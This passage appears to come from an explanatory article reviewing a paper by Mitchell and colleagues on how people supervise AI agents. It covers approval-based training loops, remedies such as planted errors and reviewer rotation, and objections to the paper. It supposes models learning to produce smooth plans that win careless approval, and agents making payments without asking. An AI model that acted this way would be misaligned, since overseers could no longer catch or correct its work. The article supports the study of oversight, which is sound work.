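Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly use people's approval to train models and evaluate agents. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, later versions may produce plans that are more confidently worded and easier to skim, and users may examine them even less.

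The loop is plausible, but their paper contains no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it doesn't show that those people would miss an agent's mistakes. The silent-defect experiment found no detectable relationship between programmers' experience with agents and how many defects they fixed. This is some evidence against a large loss of skill, though 36 people are too few to rule out a smaller one.

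Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organizations that use them. Developers could:

- have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- ask at important moments what assumption an approval depends on
- group related actions so that users can review a complete piece of work at once
- let software check anything that doesn't need human judgment.

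Organizations could:

- have employees regularly do the task without AI
- schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks
- choose reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved
- drop productivity targets that reward quick approval.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the overseers. An organization could plant known errors, or look for people whose reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. Tesla drivers did something similar when they nudged the wheel to silence a reminder.

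Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs would help, but that users also need attention and skill to use them. The third study of action records supports this, since clearer information made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers.

Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users can evaluate a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent acts for them. People will probably adapt, but not necessarily by checking more carefully. For example, many Claude Code users responded to permission prompts by turning them off.

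A third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on the approvals of inattentive users could make the problem worse.

The remedies are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents. Some may also be unpopular, because early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance. Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of working even when an overseer's judgment is poor.

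Most of the remedies are meant to help users check an agent's work and keep their own skills, and they would do less to correct beliefs about what the agent does without asking. An accountant who still does some of the books by hand may catch more errors in the payments she reviews. But if she wrongly believes that the agent asks before every payment, she won't look for payments it has already made without asking.
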